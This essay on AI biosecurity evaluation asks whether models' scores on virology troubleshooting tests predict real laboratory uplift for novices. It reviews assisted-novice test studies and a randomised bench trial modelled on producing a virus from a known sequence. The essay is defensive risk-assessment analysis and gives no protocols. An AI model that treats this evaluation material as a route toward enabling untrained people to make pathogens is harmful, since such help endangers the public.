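For a risk assessment, how the models rank matters less than whether any of them would enable an untrained person to complete laboratory work that would otherwise fail. A teacher choosing a model for first-year students faces a similar question. Troubleshooting tests provide only indirect evidence in both cases, because no novice takes part in them.

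### From a test score to a working experiment

The argument from a high score to a novice's success has three premises:

1. The model diagnoses failed experiments better than experts do on a test.
2. A novice can describe a failure well enough for the model to diagnose it.
3. The novice can recognise good advice and carry it out.

If all three are true, the novice's experiments should improve. For a risk assessment, they must also improve more than they would with a search engine.

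The yeast PCR question includes a clear ladder, a band in the positive control and a blank negative control. A novice might write only "my PCR didn't work" and attach a photograph with unlabelled lanes. The model would then lack the evidence to rule out the reagents or the machine settings. Even if its answer included diluting the sample tenfold, the novice would have to choose this over any worse suggestions and pipette the dilution accurately.

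Weakness in describing a failure, diagnosing it or carrying out the advice limits the value of strength in the other two. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80% of well-described failures, a novice describes half of all failures well, and the novice successfully carries out 60% of the correct advice. If these chances are independent and badly described failures never get fixed, the novice will repair 24% of failures. A model that correctly diagnoses 90% of well-described failures would raise this to only 27%.

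| Evidence | Model's diagnosis | Novice's description | Novice's use of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-select or multi-select test | Yes, with listed answers | No | No |
| Free-response test | Yes | No | No |
| Image question | Yes, from an image someone chose | No | No |
| Protocol repair | Yes, for faults in the text | No | No |
| Novices taking a test with a model's help | Yes | Hardly, because the question is already written | Choosing an answer, but no bench work |
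| Laboratory trial with novices | Only in combination | Only in combination | Only in combination |

### Novices with models on written tests

Zhang and colleagues gave biology tests to novices with and without access to AI models. Ten participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology or film, took the shorter tests over two months. They alternated between internet access alone and internet access plus a choice of models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks. Each usually did one task, in one of the two conditions.

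| Test | Format | Time limit | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Multi-select | 1.5 hours per question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Multi-select | 1.5 hours per question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench (one task) | Coding | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology | Multi-step design task | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Without models, novices scored close to the 3% on the VCT that guessing would give on five-statement items, but with models they scored above the expert average of 22.2%. If the five statements are independent, as in the earlier calculation, the novices judged about 55% of statements correctly without models and about 77% with them, compared with 74% for the experts.

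The scores are not strong enough evidence that the models made novices better than virologists. The novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. Two participants answered each of 60 questions, which suggests about 60 answers in each condition, so the assisted score has a standard error of about six points, more than the assisted novices' lead over the experts. The gain over internet access alone is much too large for this kind of chance error to explain, although it comes from only ten people.

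With assistance, novices' accuracy across all the tests rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

The long-form virology task was the only one of the eight benchmarks without a gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because they had given both groups the key published paper. Participants had to interpret the paper but not find it, and a model might have been especially useful for finding it. Novices also gained on a test that required short written answers. For both reasons, the result is not good evidence that models help only when a test lists the answers.

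### When the model does better alone

On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored novices who had help from models. It scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, compared with 25.3% for assisted novices, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2%.

A novice could in principle have pasted each question into the best model and copied its answer, but novices did not know in advance which model was best. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Most tried to check the models' answers, but this is difficult without knowledge of the subject. When assisted novices said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

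The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1% on its own. That comparison used 18 questions, and a few participants had found questions from the test online.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports a wider gap on the VCT, where assisted novices scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. But the novices used models from 2025, so part of that gap is due to the difference in models.

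In all these comparisons, an expert wrote the question and chose which observations to include. A novice in the laboratory has no such question to give the model, so a novice who copies the model's answers might not match its test score.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, gives some idea of how much this preparation might matter. It tests models on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, the model received the records that existed at the time, without a summary pointing to what mattered, and had to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

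An expert-written question may contain several hints about what to consider. For example, mentioning that the positive control worked signals to the model that the control matters. However, LabBench is small, each model attempted each task only once, and the grading criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so a sound alternative could lose marks. Tasks that were too easy for a model were also reworked.

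OpenAI raised a similar concern in November 2026 when it introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that use raw laboratory data. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, it warned that tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

### A trial at the bench

Written tests also leave out the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial that included it. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone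 had four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned to a group.

The participants received goals but no protocols. They had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and do the work without human guidance. They could try each task as often as they liked. The core sequence was cell culture (keeping cells alive and dividing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Together with two other tasks, it modelled the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

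Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with internet access only (6.6%). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the internet group.

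The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices completed a task with the internet alone, about 28% would be expected to complete it with access to models, and the 95% interval corresponds to a range of 15% to 52%.

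### Why nine successes settle little

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so two or three more successes in either group would have changed the comparison substantially. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial's result makes a large absolute gain unlikely. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would succeed, a gain of 15 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the observed difference in success rates runs from a loss of nine points to a gain of six. But the predicted ratio of 2.25 is still within the trial's interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62.

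Even a precise null result would not have refuted the models' diagnostic scores. The models could have diagnosed failures very well while novices described the failures badly, misunderstood the advice or lacked the skill to follow it. Much of the work was also not troubleshooting, since participants first had to find a method and choose materials. A large gain would not have confirmed the scores either, because the models might have helped by writing good protocols, so that fewer experiments failed.

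The trial therefore tests the conclusion, that novices' experiments improve, better than it tests any one premise. To find out which premise failed, researchers have to look at what participants asked and how they used the answers.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

A common explanation for the small effect is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation, because a video can show cell handling better than text can.

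Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the cloning task. Participants had to choose which DNA fragments to join before they did any bench work. The original analysis counted 56 people with model access as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Bench skill had looked like the main obstacle because only 12 of the 56 completed the task.

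After checking the laboratory notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 people had used both the right fragments and a suitable method. The success rate among those who could have succeeded was therefore 41% rather than 21%. The higher figure may overstate how well the others would have done with the right fragments, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their laboratory work.

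The error is similar to the long-list problem in free-response grading. Someone who requests several fragments will probably include the right one but still has to decide which to use.

Mistakes by the models were often the cause. Hindustan Times quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong". These mistakes show that a model can beat experts on one kind of laboratory question and mislead novices on another. The VCT scores need not have been too high, because choosing DNA fragments requires analyzing their sequences, which a virology troubleshooting score doesn't measure.

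### Do the tests overstate or understate the help?

Tests with listed answers are likely to overstate how much a model would help, because the options supply the hypotheses. The experts scored much lower on ProtocolQA without options, which fits this view. Hong and colleagues add that experts wrote the VCT and LAB-Bench questions using technical terms, although people often treat the scores as predictions of help to novices. An expert may notice a wrong answer and ask a better question, but a novice may not notice it.

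On the other hand, a test that allows only one question and one reply may understate how much a model can help a novice. In the laboratory, a student can send a photograph of the gel, answer follow-up questions, run a check and report the result. In the earlier example with two possible causes, rerunning the PCR with good template raised the chance of a correct diagnosis from 67% to 90%. A model that suggests this check could do better in the laboratory than on a test that requires an immediate answer.

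The evidence that novices benefit from longer conversations is mixed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, assisted novices' scores rose over time on most tests, while the internet group's barely changed. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, and neither heavier use of the models nor more uploaded images predicted success in cell culture. People whose cells were dying may have uploaded more images, so the images may still have been useful.

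Both effects can occur at once. For novices using the models of mid-2025, the overstatement seems to have been the larger effect, since models that outscored most virologists on the VCT produced at most a modest gain in the laboratory. That might change with newer models if they prompt users for missing information and handle vague questions better.

### Evidence on the models of 2026

No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026. The closest evidence comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes found in the trial's transcripts and respond better to poor prompts. They expect that future trials could find larger gains. This is plausible, but any gain from better advice also depends on the novice's choices and bench work, and on how well the internet group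 does without that advice.

Trials are slow compared with model releases. Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. Four people had spent more than a year preparing it. He proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model. He also warns that trials may underestimate what models can do, because participants need time to learn to use the models and other developers may later build helpful tools around them.

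A cheaper experiment could test separately how the novice's description affects a model's advice. Researchers could collect messages that novices wrote about failed experiments, then ask specialists to describe the same failures from the notebooks and photographs. They would give a model each version separately, without answer options, and specialists would mark the advice without knowing which version it was based on. The difference in marks would show how much a novice's description lowers the quality of the advice. Researchers could repeat the comparison for each new model without another eight weeks in the laboratory.
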